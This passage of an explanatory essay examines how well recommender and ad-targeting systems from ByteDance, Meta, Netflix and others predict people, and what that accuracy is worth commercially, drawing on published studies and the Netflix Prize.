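A recommender that trains only overnight misses interests that emerge during the day. *Monolith* (2022), by Zhuoran Liu and colleagues, describes a faster system from ByteDance, the company that created TikTok. The system matches each recommendation with the person's response, trains on the result, and sends the changed embeddings to the live system within minutes. It updates slower-changing parts of the model about once a day. It also gives each user and item its own embedding. Many systems save memory by making some users or items share an embedding, which mixes up the tastes of unrelated people. In a week-long live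 test on an advertising model, continuous training improved a standard measure of ranking accuracy by 14 to 18 per cent over training in batches. The paper reports that Monolith is used in a recommendation service ByteDance sells to other companies, so it isn't direct evidence of how TikTok works.

Meta's main advance was to process a person's history much as a language model processes text. The older design, DLRM, relied on thousands of features engineers had prepared, such as a user's past click rate on a topic. The newer design, HSTU, takes the history as a sequence of items and actions (saw this video, liked it, saw that one, skipped it) and predicts how the person will respond to the next item. Transformers normally divide a fixed amount of attention among earlier items, which can make ten cooking videos look much like one. Zhai and colleagues removed that limit because the number of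 related items in a history indicates how strong the person's interest is.

In its developers' tests, HSTU kept improving with more computing power. The older design stopped improving at around 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), whereas HSTU models reached 1.5 trillion. That gives an advantage to companies that can afford the hardware, although data mattered more than design in one of the tests, which measured how often each system's top 100 suggestions included the right item. The older design scored 29.0 per cent and the best HSTU version 36.9 per cent. An HSTU version that used only the content of the items, without the usual records of who had engaged with which, scored 11.6 per cent.

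*Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Ding, Course and colleagues, 2026) then extended the histories to 16,000 actions. A standard transformer compares every action with every earlier one, so doubling the history quadruples the computation. ULTRA-HSTU restricts most comparisons to two windows of the history, so computation grows only in proportion to the history's length. A related Meta model uses 5,000 past events for Instagram Reels, and *SlimPer* (2026) puts the model's overall effect at roughly ten times that of a typical successful launch.

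The most recent change is to score whole lists. A model that scores each video separately may choose ten good videos that are tedious to watch in a row. *LIGE-GR* (Srinivas, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that predicts the response to each video given the ones before it, and multiplies that video's value by the chance that the person will still be watching. If that chance falls by a tenth after each video, the tenth in the list counts for 39 per cent of its value.

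In *UniFormer* (2026), the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou tested its own new ranking model. *ConnectionMind* (2026) describes a Meta system that combines language models with information about people's friends.

| System | Reported gain over the previous system in live tests |
|---|---|
| HSTU, Meta, 2024 | 12.4% on the main engagement measure, 4.4% on the main consumption measure |
| ULTRA-HSTU, Meta, February 2026 | 4.11% on a consumption measure, 2.27% to 8.2% on engagement measures |
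| UniFormer, Kuaishou, June 2026 | 0.73% more watch time on the main app, 1.11% on the Lite app |
| ConnectionMind, Meta, August 2026 | 0.43% more watch time |
| LIGE-GR, Meta, September 2026 | 1.14% more time on Instagram Reels, 0.72% on Facebook Video |

Companies are more likely to publish their successes, so these figures probably overstate what an ordinary change achieves. Large gains in predicting historical data can also lead to smaller gains once people use the system. ConnectionMind improved prediction by 88 per cent in a test on historical data, but people watched less than half a per cent more video.

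All these tests compare a new ranking system with an already good one, so they don't show how much engagement would disappear without personalised ranking. A randomised experiment on X by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) comes closer to showing this. They found that switching users from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised engagement and also affected political opinions. But the people and posts were already on X, so the experiment measured only what ranking added.

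### How attention becomes revenue

Advertising revenue from a feed equals the time people spend on it multiplied by the number of ads per minute and the average price of an ad. Suppose someone watches Reels for 30 minutes a day and sees one ad a minute. The 1.14 per cent gain from LIGE-GR would add about 20 seconds of viewing a day, or one more ad every three days. Across a billion such people, that is about 340 million more ads a day.

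Revenue may not rise by the full 1.14 per cent, because advertisers' budgets may not grow to match. Some of the extra viewing may also replace time spent in another part of the same app. In Kuaishou's test, watch time on the Lite app rose by 1.11 per cent, but total time in the app rose by only 0.26 per cent.

Longer sessions are easier to get than a larger audience. ULTRA-HSTU raised consumption by 4.11 per cent. Meta also reported two "top-line" measures, a group that includes visits and daily users, and the better one rose by 0.217 per cent, though Meta regards even 0.05 per cent on that measure as highly significant. The tests lasted only 30 days, however, and better recommendations might bring in more people over several years.

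Extra viewing also produces more data, which can improve the ads as well as the feed. Meta's *Memento* (2026) searches more than a year of a person's past engagement for the parts most relevant to a given ad. It raised the click-through rate on Facebook's Feed and Reels by 1 per cent and the conversion rate by 1.2 per cent. A new competitor could adopt the same method immediately, but it would have to keep its users for a year to have a comparable history to search.

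## How well these systems predict people, and how far they change them

"Superhuman" has a clear meaning in chess, because an engine and a person can play the same game. No person could compete with Meta's ad models at predicting clicks, if only because there are too many to predict. The closest comparisons are experiments in which software and people judged the same personalities, predicted reactions to the same jokes or chose stories for the same news site. The software usually won, but by much smaller margins than in chess.

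### Contests between software and people

In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell compared how accurately software and Facebook friends judged people's personalities. The study's 86,220 volunteers completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. The researchers used software to predict the volunteers' scores from the pages and posts they had liked on Facebook. The software's predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the scores, compared with 0.49 for the friends' judgements, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match.

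Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Here, the software accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in the volunteers' scores and the friends for about 24 per cent, so both left most of it unexplained.

The software's margin over human judges depended on how many likes the volunteer had. Parker (2015), in *Michal Kosinski*, reports that it needed 10 likes to beat a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend, 150 to beat a family member and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user had about 227. But the human judges were at a disadvantage because they described the person on a 10-item form, which is less precise than the 100-item test they were trying to match. That test also measured only how the volunteers saw themselves. The researchers partly addressed this by checking the judgements against substance use, political attitudes and physical health.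 The software's judgements predicted these better than the friends' did, and for some outcomes better than the volunteers' own ratings.

*Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) found that recommender systems predicted which jokes people would find funny better than strangers, friends or relatives could. Valley News (2016), working from an earlier draft, describes one of the studies. The researchers recruited 61 pairs of visitors at a Chicago museum, most of them friends or family. Each person rated 12 jokes, then saw four of their companion's ratings and predicted the other eight. The software also worked from four ratings, but it had a model of how 454 people had rated the jokes, and its predictions were more accurate.

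*It's No Joke* reports a study of 75 pairs, most of whom had known each other for over five years. The software picked the jokes people found funniest 61 per cent of the time, and the human judges did so 57 per cent of the time. If each choice was between two jokes, random guessing would score 50 per cent, so the software beat chance by 11 points and the people by 7. The software could do this without special insight into anyone's humour, because it had hundreds of sets of ratings showing which jokes most people like and which ones appeal to the same people. A friend reading the jokes for the first time has no way to know either, so the contest largely measured the value of the ratings.

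Yeomans and colleagues also found that people were reluctant to rely on the software, partly because human recommendations seemed easier to understand. Feeds largely avoid that obstacle because the software's choices are already on the screen when the app opens.

eWeek's *Who is Funnier, Humans or AI?* (2025) reports a more recent contest, in which AI produced funnier captions for memes than people did on average, although people wrote the very best ones. Writing a joke is a different task from predicting who will laugh at it, so the result has little bearing on recommender systems.

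### A news editor against an algorithm

*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) reports the most commercially realistic comparison of editors and software, run on a large German news site from December 2017 to May 2018. The site is funded by advertising and has more than 20 million visitors a month. Editors chose about 80 articles for the homepage and put them in order. On randomly selected visits, software filled the fourth slot with the article it predicted that reader was most likely to click. On the other visits, the slot showed the editors' choice, which was the same for everyone.

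In a simple comparison of all visits, the algorithm got 1.1 per cent fewer clicks on the fourth slot. But about a fifth of the sample were people who visited only once, and the software had no history for them. When the researchers compared each reader's visits with the same reader's other visits, the algorithm got about 4 per cent more clicks.

Whether the algorithm beat the editors depended mostly on how much personal data it had on each reader. Editors did better with readers who had visited up to three times before. The algorithm moved ahead at around five past visits, and at 50 it got 18.5 per cent more clicks than the editors. Further visits added little. The algorithm also needed recent data. When a coding error stopped updates to readers' histories for a week, it fell behind the editors again, though less so for readers with long histories. It also did worse on days of surprising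 news, when past clicks were a poor guide to what people wanted to read.

Readers with mainstream tastes were easier to predict. The algorithm matched the editors for these readers even without personal data, and its recommendations to them improved as more people used the site, but extra users did not help it with readers who had unusual tastes. A larger audience therefore improves recommendations only when new users resemble existing ones, which limits how much a site gains from size alone.

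The editors had to pick one order for millions of people, and they may have wanted to inform readers as well as collect clicks. Even so, the researchers found that they strongly favoured the categories people clicked most. The editors also selected all the articles the software could choose from. In the published version of the study, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) calculate that the best combination of editors and software would raise clicks by up to 13 per cent. Kizielewicz (2023), in *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?*, reports that experienced editors did better than inexperienced ones. But the site used a method that Google engineers had published in 2010, so a current system would probably need fewer visits to overtake the editors.

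The recommendations in this experiment also changed what people did. Readers who saw them clicked on a narrower range of topics, and the effect grew with repeat visits. Some of the narrowing was almost automatic, because the software picked articles from each reader's favourite categories.

### A small advantage on rare events

The fourth slot on the German site got an average of 27 clicks per 1,000 visits. An 18.5 per cent improvement on that rate means five more clicks per 1,000 visits. Even when the algorithm had a long history to work from, it usually offered an article that the reader ignored.

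Advertising is similar. If an ad has a click-through rate of 1 per cent, anyone who predicts that nobody will click it will be right 99 per cent of the time but of no use to the advertiser. The money comes from telling a 1 per cent chance of a click from a slightly higher one. If a new model raises the average click rate from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent, 989 of every 1,000 showings still end without a click, but a billion showings produce a million more clicks.

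Software that predicts clicks can fairly be called superhuman over a great many showings, but not for what it can do with any one person. Its advantage is visible only when someone adds up the results, whereas a chess engine's superiority over a human is obvious in almost every game.

### What data brokers get wrong

How well software predicts people also depends on whose records it uses. Data brokers collect browsing records from many websites, infer what sort of person uses each browser, and sell advertisers ready-made audiences based on those inferences. In *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019) tested more than 90 of these audiences from 19 brokers. In two of their three studies they compared the brokers' labels with what people had told a survey company about themselves.

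| Audience | Average share of labels that were right | Share expected from picking people at random |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 42.3% | about 50% |
| Men aged 25–54 | 24.4% | 26.5% |
| People aged 25–34 | 25.7% | 18% |
| People aged 35–44 | 32.0% | 18% |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% |
| Interested in sport | 87.4% | 67% |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% |

The best of 14 data brokers identified people's gender correctly 62.7 per cent of the time, and the worst 25.7 per cent. Accuracy was 51.4 per cent in households without children and 37.2 per cent in households with them, perhaps because families share computers. The brokers did better on interests, but most Australians are interested in sport, so guessing that someone is will usually be right.

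Neumann and colleagues also hired six ad-buying platforms to show a charity's ads to men aged 25 to 54. These platforms use software to choose both the audience data and the websites where ads appear. On average, 59 per cent of the ads reached men in that age group, more than double the 26.5 per cent expected by chance, but the rate ranged from 40 to 72 per cent across platforms. After counting the extra cost of the data and software, the researchers concluded that paying to target an audience is often a bad deal unless the ad space itself is expensive.

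*Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study of 15 brokers, found that brokers were more likely to have profiles of well-off people, and that those profiles were more likely to be accurate. People on lower incomes tend to spend less time online and own fewer devices, so they leave fewer records. Differences between the brokers' methods explained almost none of the variation in accuracy.

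These failures do not apply directly to Google or Meta. A broker often has to guess who is using a browser, whereas Facebook's users log in. A platform's ad model can also work without a correct label, because it predicts clicks directly from past behaviour. For example, a woman who regularly buys shoes for her husband is a good prospect for a men's shoe ad, even if an audience of "men" would exclude her.

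### Predicting a sale and causing one

An advertiser needs to know whether an ad will change what someone does, because a person who is about to buy anyway is easy to predict but not worth an ad. If a shop can advertise to 1,000 regular customers or to 1,000 people who barely know it, the regulars will probably buy more, but the ad may lead to more additional sales among the others.

| Group of 1,000 people | Sales without the ad | Sales with the ad | Sales the ad caused |
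|---|---|---|---|
| Regular customers | 200 | 201 | 1 |
| People who barely know the shop | 10 | 15 | 5 |

A model that predicts conversions will rank the regular customers first, because they produce 201 sales after seeing the ad, against 15 from the other group. Yet the ad has five times as much effect on the second group. If the shop pays for each recorded conversion, the platform earns far more from the regular customers. It earns that money by predicting very accurately who will buy, with almost no influence over what anyone buys.

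eBay found itself close to this position with its search ads. For years it paid for ads on searches for its own name. In 2012 it stopped buying them on Yahoo's and Microsoft's search engines while continuing on Google. About 99.5 per cent of the clicks it gave up came back through the ordinary, unpaid link to eBay on the same page. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, found no measurable short-term benefit from these brand ads.

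eBay also advertised on searches for the things people sell there, such as guitars or phones. To test those ads, it switched them off for 60 days in about 30 per cent of US market areas. The ads did bring in new and infrequent customers. But most of the money went on clicks from regular customers, who bought as much without them, and eBay lost an estimated 63 cents of every dollar it spent. Conventional methods had made the same ads look highly profitable, because people who search for a guitar and click an ad are often about to buy a guitar.

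### Why returns are hard to measure

Few advertisers can tell from one experiment whether their ads are profitable. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 experiments by large US retailers and financial firms, which spent $2.8 million on the ads. Each experiment compared people who could see the ads with a randomly chosen group who could not. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. With an interval that wide, a firm whose best estimate was a 20 per cent profit could not rule out a 30 per cent loss or a 70 per cent profit.

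The difficulty is that ads are cheap and purchases are erratic. The 2013 draft of the paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, works through a typical campaign that costs 14 cents per person. If the retailer keeps half of each sale as gross profit, the ads must raise sales by 35 cents a person to return 25 per cent. Average sales over the period are $7 a person, but most people buy nothing and a few buy a lot, so the standard deviation is $75. With *N* people in each group, the usual test of whether the ads did anything is

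*t* = √(*N*/2) × (effect / standard deviation)

A *t* of about 2 or more is usually convincing. With 100,000 people in each group, the expected value is 1.04, so the retailer would probably conclude that a profitable campaign had done nothing. With a million in each group it rises to 3.3, which is enough to show that the ads had some effect, but not that they made money. Breaking even takes 28 cents of extra sales per person, only 7 cents less than a 25 per cent return. Because that gap is one-fifth of the ads' total effect, detecting it takes 25 times as many people, or about 50 million in all. Only three of the 25 experiments were large enough to reliably distinguish a 50 per cent return from zero.

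Without a randomised control group, targeting distorts estimates of an ad's effect. Lewis and Rao give the example of an ad that costs half a cent to show, for a product that yields $30 of profit per sale. The ad breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000 to buy. If the targeting selects people who were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy, the difference in sales between people who saw the ad and people who didn't will be 600 times the ad's effect. Even if they were only one point more likely to buy, the difference would be 60 times the effect.

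Analysts often try to remove this bias by comparing people who saw an ad with similar people who did not. Brett Gordon, Florian Zettelmeyer and others tested this approach at Facebook by checking its results against randomised trials. Their first study, *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (2018), used 15 US trials, each with between 2 million and 150 million users, according to slides by Gordon and Zettelmeyer (2016). The matching methods generally overestimated the effect of the ads. Gordon and colleagues report that in half of the trials, every method's estimate of the increase in purchases was off by a factor of three.

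In a second study, *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) compared the non-randomised methods with 663 randomised trials. They had more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, far more than an advertiser would normally get. For outcomes close to a purchase, the median increase in the trials was 6 per cent, and the other methods were typically off by 62 percentage points. For earlier steps, such as visiting a website, the median increase was 28 per cent and the typical error was 115 points.

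The effect of Facebook's ads is hard to measure partly because Facebook is good at prediction. The better its models pick out likely buyers, the more those people differ from everyone else, and the harder it is for an outsider to find a fair comparison group. Gordon and colleagues conclude that methods that rely on such comparisons may not work until platforms record details of individual auctions. For now, an advertiser who wants a reliable estimate usually needs a randomised trial, often with help from the company selling the ads. Lewis and Rao expect this to favour very large advertisers, since only they can run trials big enough to be informative.

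### Whether the revenue depends on belief

Tim Hwang, who once worked on public policy at Google, took these doubts further in his 2020 book *Subprime Attention Crisis*. He compares the market for automated advertising with the market for mortgage-backed securities before the 2008 crash. Buyers cannot see clearly what they are getting, and much of the ad space is worth little because people ignore or block ads and automated programs generate fake views. The companies between buyers and sellers profit from keeping buyers confident. Hwang argues that revenue depends more on advertisers' belief in targeting than on its results, and that spending could collapse if they lost that belief.

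Some evidence suggests that few advertisers can tell what their ads earn. eBay, a sophisticated internet company, spent heavily on ads that did little for it. Lewis and Rao found that otherwise similar firms in the same industry spend vastly different amounts on advertising, which would make sense if few of them knew what it earned. Advertisers also kept buying audiences from data brokers when those audiences were no better than a random selection.

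But an effect that is hard to measure may still be large enough to make the ads profitable. Lewis and Rao's wide confidence intervals are consistent with big profits as well as losses. The Facebook trials are better evidence, and their median results were positive at every stage from a website visit to a purchase. They show that the ads have some effect, but not that they are profitable, because a 6 per cent increase in purchases can be very profitable or a waste of money, depending on the price of the ads and the margin on each sale.

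eBay was also an unusual advertiser, since almost every American with a computer already knew its name. Lewis and Rao warn that their own findings may not apply to small firms or new products. A new shop with hardly any other customers can turn its ads on and off and see the difference in its sales. Hwang's argument is therefore more convincing for famous brands and bought audiences than for small businesses that find most of their customers through Instagram or Google.

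Since the book came out, the market has grown instead of collapsing. Facebook took in $21.2 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2020, and Meta took in nearly three times as much in the same quarter of 2026. Growth alone can't refute Hwang, because mortgage lending also grew for years before 2008. Most advertisers can cut their spending at a few days' notice but have increased it, which does count against him. That evidence is not conclusive, though, because eBay could also have stopped at any time and kept paying for ads on its own name until someone ran the experiment.

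## The Netflix Prize and what extra accuracy is worth

Advertisers seldom know what better targeting earns them. Netflix, which sells subscriptions, has published far more about the value of its predictions. It once ran a public contest that measured how much more accurate those predictions could become, and its researchers have since estimated how much viewing depends on them.

### The contest

In 2006 Netflix rented out DVDs by post. Customers rated films from one to five stars, and a program called Cinematch used those ratings to predict what customers would think of films they hadn't seen. *The Million Dollar Programming Prize* (Bell, Bennett and colleagues, 2009) explains why the company turned to outsiders. Academics had published many rival methods but had tested them on only a few million ratings. Netflix had about a billion, and its small team would have needed a long time to test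 every method at that scale. Reed Hastings, the chief executive, suggested a contest.

Netflix released 100 million ratings that 480,000 anonymous customers had given to nearly 18,000 films. The data just fitted in a laptop's memory, so almost anyone could enter. Netflix held back almost 3 million newer ratings for the contestants to predict. Teams could submit once a day, and a public leaderboard showed how well they did on half the hidden ratings. Netflix kept secret the scores on the other half, the test set, and used them to pick the winner, which made it harder to win by trial and error.

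The measure of accuracy was the root mean squared error, or RMSE. For *N* ratings,

RMSE = √( sum of (predicted rating − actual rating)² / *N* )

If a program predicts 4, 3 and 2 stars for films that a customer rates 5, 3 and 4, its errors are 1, 0 and 2. The average of their squares is 1.67, and its square root is 1.29. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so one error of two stars counts as much as four errors of one star.

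Predicting each film's average rating for every user gave a root mean squared error (RMSE) of 1.0540. Netflix's own system, Cinematch, scored 0.9525 on the test set, an improvement that *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012) puts at about 9.5 per cent. Netflix offered $1 million to the first team to cut Cinematch's error by another 10 per cent, to 0.8572, and $50,000 a year for progress. More than 50,000 people took part. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of three teams, won in September 2009 with 0.8567. A rival team matched that score but submitted its entry 20 minutes later.

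Three years of work had reduced the typical error by just under a tenth of a star. That figure may understate the effect on what customers saw, because a recommender shows only the films at the top of its list, and their predicted ratings are similar. Yehuda Koren, one of the winners, argued during the contest that even a 1 per cent improvement in RMSE could noticeably change a user's top ten.

### How matrix factorization predicts a rating

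The best single method in the first year's winning entry was matrix factorization, which describes each viewer and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from the product of the two lists. Suppose a film's two numbers measure how comic and how violent it is, and a viewer's two numbers measure how much that person likes comedy and violence. The program multiplies the two comedy numbers, multiplies the two violence numbers, and adds both results to an average rating, here 3.6 stars.

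| | Comedy (0.8, 0.2) | War film (−0.4, 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (1.0, −0.5) | 4.3 stars | 2.6 stars |
| Ben (−0.2, 0.9) | 3.6 stars | 4.8 stars |

For Ana and the comedy, the sum is 1.0 × 0.8 + (−0.5) × 0.2, or 0.7, which takes the prediction to 4.3 stars.

The program works out these numbers itself, starting with arbitrary values and adjusting them as it goes through the known ratings. If Ana gives the comedy 5 stars, the prediction was 0.7 too low, so the program slightly changes her numbers and the film's to raise the prediction. After many passes, films that the same people like have similar numbers, even though the program has no information about plots or actors. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, note that some of the learned dimensions match recognisable qualities, such as quirkiness, while others are ones people can't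 interpret.

Real models used more numbers for each customer and film, typically 20 to 40 according to Bell and colleagues. The contest data covered 8.5 billion possible pairs of customer and film but included ratings for only 1.2 per cent of them. With 40 numbers for every customer and film, the program can use about 20 million numbers in all to predict every missing rating. The embeddings in Meta's ad models are a later development of the same idea.

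Matrix factorization is poor at spotting strong links within a small group of films, such as the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. An older method, nearest neighbours, predicts a rating from the customer's ratings of the most similar films. It catches those links but works best with 50 films or fewer, so it ignores much of the history of a customer who has rated many films. Bell and colleagues therefore combined the two. They also found that the choice of films a person rated was informative, whatever the scores. Somebody who has rated a lot of fantasy films will probably like *The Lord of the Rings*, even if they gave those films rather low marks.

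### Where the accuracy came from

Bell, Koren and Volinsky, then all at AT&T Labs, won the first progress prize in 2007 with an improvement of 8.43 per cent. Their entry blended 107 sets of predictions and had taken more than 2,000 hours of work, according to *Netflix Recommendations* (Amatriain and Basilico, 2012), an account by two Netflix engineers. Netflix took only the two strongest methods from it, matrix factorization and the restricted Boltzmann machine (a simple kind of neural network).

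| Method | RMSE | Compared with Cinematch |
|---|---|---|
| Each film's average rating | 1.0540 | 10.7% worse |
| Cinematch | 0.9525 | – |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine alone | 0.8990 | 5.6% better |
| Matrix factorization alone | 0.8914 | 6.4% better |
| Simple blend of those two | 0.88 | 7.6% better |
| Blend of 107 sets of predictions, 2007 | 0.87 | 8.4% better |
| Winning blend, 2009 | 0.8567 | 10.1% better |

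Matrix factorization alone achieved nearly two thirds of the winner's improvement, and the simple blend about three quarters. Everything else in the 107-part entry added less than one percentage point. The last 1.6 points took another two years. In spring 2009, when their improvement had reached 9.63 per cent, Bell and colleagues wrote that each step had been harder than the one before, presumably because they had already used most of the clues in the data.

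Even the two chosen methods needed more work before Netflix could use them. They could handle the contest's 100 million ratings but not the more than 5 billion Netflix had by then, and they couldn't adjust as members added new ratings. Netflix's engineers solved both problems, and the methods were still running in 2012.

Netflix never deployed the winning blend, which combined hundreds of models. Amatriain and Basilico give two reasons. Engineers tried some of the new methods on past data and judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the effort of putting them into service. Netflix's business had also changed with the launch of streaming in 2007, a year into the contest. DVD customers chose carefully and days ahead, because swapping a disc took more than a day. Streaming viewers could try several films in one evening, and Netflix could see which ones they finished. Predicting star ratings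 became less useful than predicting what somebody would play and enjoy that night.

The second reason makes the first weaker evidence of what extra accuracy is worth. Netflix decided that the last few points of accuracy were worth less than its engineers' time, but partly because the contest had measured accuracy at a task the company was moving away from.

### The billion-dollar estimate

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) both worked at Netflix, which then had more than 65 million members. In *The Netflix Recommender System*, they wrote that they thought personalisation and recommendations together "save us more than $1B per year".

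Netflix was losing a low single-digit percentage of its subscribers each month, many of them because a payment had failed. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt credit years of work on recommendations with cutting the monthly cancellation rate by several percentage points. Members who stay longer pay more in total, and the company has to recruit fewer replacements.

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt do not show how they calculated the $1 billion saving, but a rough check is possible. With 65 million members, each percentage point of monthly cancellations is 650,000 people a month, or 7.8 million a year. If recommendations had cut the monthly rate by three points, a saving of $1 billion a year would be about $43 for each cancellation avoided, which is plausible. The estimate depends heavily on the size of that cut, however, and they do not explain how they separated the effect of recommendations from that of better programmes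 or easier access on televisions and phones.

Netflix's experiments suggest that any single improvement did much less. Retention was already so high that changing it by even 0.1 per cent took a substantial improvement. In a test where half the members stay, detecting a difference that small takes about 2 million people in each group. Netflix found several clear successes every year, but more often a new algorithm raised viewing without measurably affecting cancellations. More often still, it only drew viewing away from another part of the service.

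Recommendations that looked better could also do worse. Netflix tested two lists of similar titles for people who had watched *House of Cards*. One seemed more relevant and included the original British series, but the other, which leaned more towards popular titles, did better in the test.

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt also report that recommendations influenced about 80 per cent of the hours people streamed, with search accounting for the rest. That figure measures how people reached a programme, not how much viewing would be lost without recommendations, since many people would search for the same programme or settle for a different one.

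### How much viewing depends on the algorithm

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) make a more direct estimate in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, a revised version of a 2025 working paper. They used 35 days of viewing data from 2 million American users choosing from about 7,000 titles. In their model, each user either picks one title a day or watches nothing. A title's appeal depends on how well it fits the user's viewing history, and it increases if Netflix recommends the title.

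Netflix recommends titles that people would probably like anyway, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a recommendation from existing taste. To do so, the researchers used the small amount of randomness that Netflix adds to its recommendations to learn about its users. They then checked the model against a separate experiment in which Netflix showed some groups more of one category, such as films or unscripted programmes. The model's predictions of which titles people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with their actual choices.

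The researchers used the model to predict what engagement would be if simpler systems replaced Netflix's current one. They defined engagement as the chance that a user plays anything on a given day. They also measured concentration by adding up the squares of every title's share of viewing, which gives a higher figure when viewing is concentrated on fewer titles.

| What Netflix recommends | Change in engagement | Change in concentration |
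|---|---|---|
| Titles picked at random | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Titles picked by matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% |

Even with random recommendations, 84 per cent of engagement would remain, because people would still search and see the row of programmes they had already started. A list of hits, which requires no knowledge of the individual, recovers 4 of the 16 lost percentage points. Matrix factorization, a method in the public literature since the contest, recovers 12 of the 16. Netflix's newer systems account for the last 4.

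The researchers used a plain, untuned version of matrix factorization, so a well-engineered one might have lost less than 4 per cent. But they think their estimates are probably too low, because their model assumes that people would go on trusting the recommendations after they got worse. A month of data also can't show how many disappointed members would eventually cancel.

Zielnicki and four co-authors were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company, and the fifth co-author, Guy Aridor of Northwestern University, was a paid contractor. The six call the 4 per cent economically large. Citing internal estimates, they write that going back to matrix factorization would now cost Netflix about as much as Gomez-Uribe and Hunt's figures imply for going from matrix factorization back to popularity rankings in 2015. But the billion dollars in the 2015 paper was for personalisation and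 recommendations as a whole, not for that step alone. A $1 billion loss today would be about 2 per cent of Netflix's 2025 revenue of $45.2 billion.

To explain why people so often watch what Netflix recommends, the study also compares users who are recommended a title with average users who aren't, and divides the difference in their chance of watching it into three parts. Selection accounts for 51.3 per cent. This part would exist without the recommendation, because Netflix picks people who already lean towards the title. Exposure, the effect of showing the title to an average user, accounts for 6.8 per cent. Targeting accounts for the other 41.9 per cent, and is the extra effect that comes from picking people who respond more strongly than average.

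Showing a title to an average user roughly triples the chance that they watch it, even though exposure accounts for only 6.8 per cent of the increase in viewing. If 1 in 1,000 average users would watch a title without being shown it, 3 in 1,000 would watch if shown it, as would about 30 in 1,000 of the people Netflix picks. Of the 29 extra viewers, 15 come from selection, 2 from exposure and 12 from targeting. The recommendation did not cause the first 15, just as eBay's ads did not cause its regular customers to buy. It did cause the other 14, and 12 of those depended on choosing the right people. With matrix factorization, the three parts would be about the same size.

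Moderately popular titles gain most from targeting. Hits such as *Stranger Things* need little extra promotion, and very obscure titles appeal to too few people. In Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026), Aridor argues that a catalogue as deep as Netflix's makes sense only if the company can match moderately popular titles with their audiences. Good recommendations may therefore make it worthwhile to buy programmes that would otherwise go unwatched, a benefit that does not show up in a month of engagement figures.

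Netflix has also tested its recent progress directly, by freezing the recommendation system for one group of subscribers from February to April 2025 while another group received every improvement as it came out. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 8.5 million people. After about two months, the group with the updates watched 0.37 per cent more hours than the other group and had 0.21 per cent more days with at least one play. Its viewing also shifted from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles. All the researchers worked at Netflix during the project, but random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the model's predictions.

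The two-month gain of 0.21 per cent is about a twentieth of the 4 per cent that separates the current system from matrix factorization. At that pace Netflix would have gained the full 4 per cent in a little over three years, but it took about ten. Either progress in early 2025 was unusually fast or gains measured over two months don't fully add up over the years. Either way, these results don't show that engagement has stopped improving. The flattening is easier to see in what Netflix earns from each improvement.

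### Why a subscription flattens the returns

A subscriber pays the same monthly fee whether a film is perfect or just good enough. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt cite research suggesting that a typical member gives up after 60 to 90 seconds, having looked at 10 to 20 titles. The recommender has to show them one appealing title before then.

If a viewer looks at 20 titles and each has the same independent chance *q* of appealing, the chance that at least one appeals is 1 − (1 − *q*)²⁰. An ad platform, by contrast, makes another sale with every additional click.

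| Chance that each item appeals | Evenings out of 100 when the viewer finds something | Clicks on 100 ads |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64 | 5 |
| 10% | 88 | 10 |
| 20% | 99 | 20 |

Doubling the accuracy from 5 to 10 per cent saves 24 evenings in 100 from being wasted. Doubling it again saves only 11 more, and after that there is almost nothing left to gain. The number of ad clicks, by contrast, doubles each time. Netflix gains even less from extra accuracy because members pay a subscription fee, so a wasted evening costs it nothing unless it helps to persuade the member to cancel. An ad auction puts a separate price on each prediction, so a small improvement can earn money the same day.

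The supply of good programmes also limits what extra accuracy is worth. *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization* (Agrawal, Athey and colleagues, 2026) found that the gains from personalisation on an educational platform came mostly in a user's first weeks. As people used up the material that suited them best, the quality of the remaining matches fell sharply, and the shortage of content seemed to matter more than how sophisticated the algorithm was. A streaming service has the same problem with a member who has already seen its best thrillers. Social feeds have less of this problem because their users post new material all day.

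The contrast with advertising is a matter of degree. Ad prices also depend on advertisers' budgets, and by Netflix's own estimates, a 4 per cent difference in engagement is still worth a lot. Netflix's business has become more like Meta's since 2015, when all of its revenue came from subscription fees. It now offers a cheaper plan with advertisements, and it can sell more ads when people on that plan watch more.

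## What Apple's tracking rule showed about the value of targeting

Netflix can estimate the value of its recommendations by giving some subscribers a worse version. Apple in effect ran a similar test on Meta in April 2021, when it began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Most people refused. Meta kept its engineers, models and audience, but it lost much of its offsite data, the records of what people do on those other apps and websites. Economists treat the change as a natural experiment, an outside event that affects some firms more than others, so that they can estimate its effect.

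### The missing purchases

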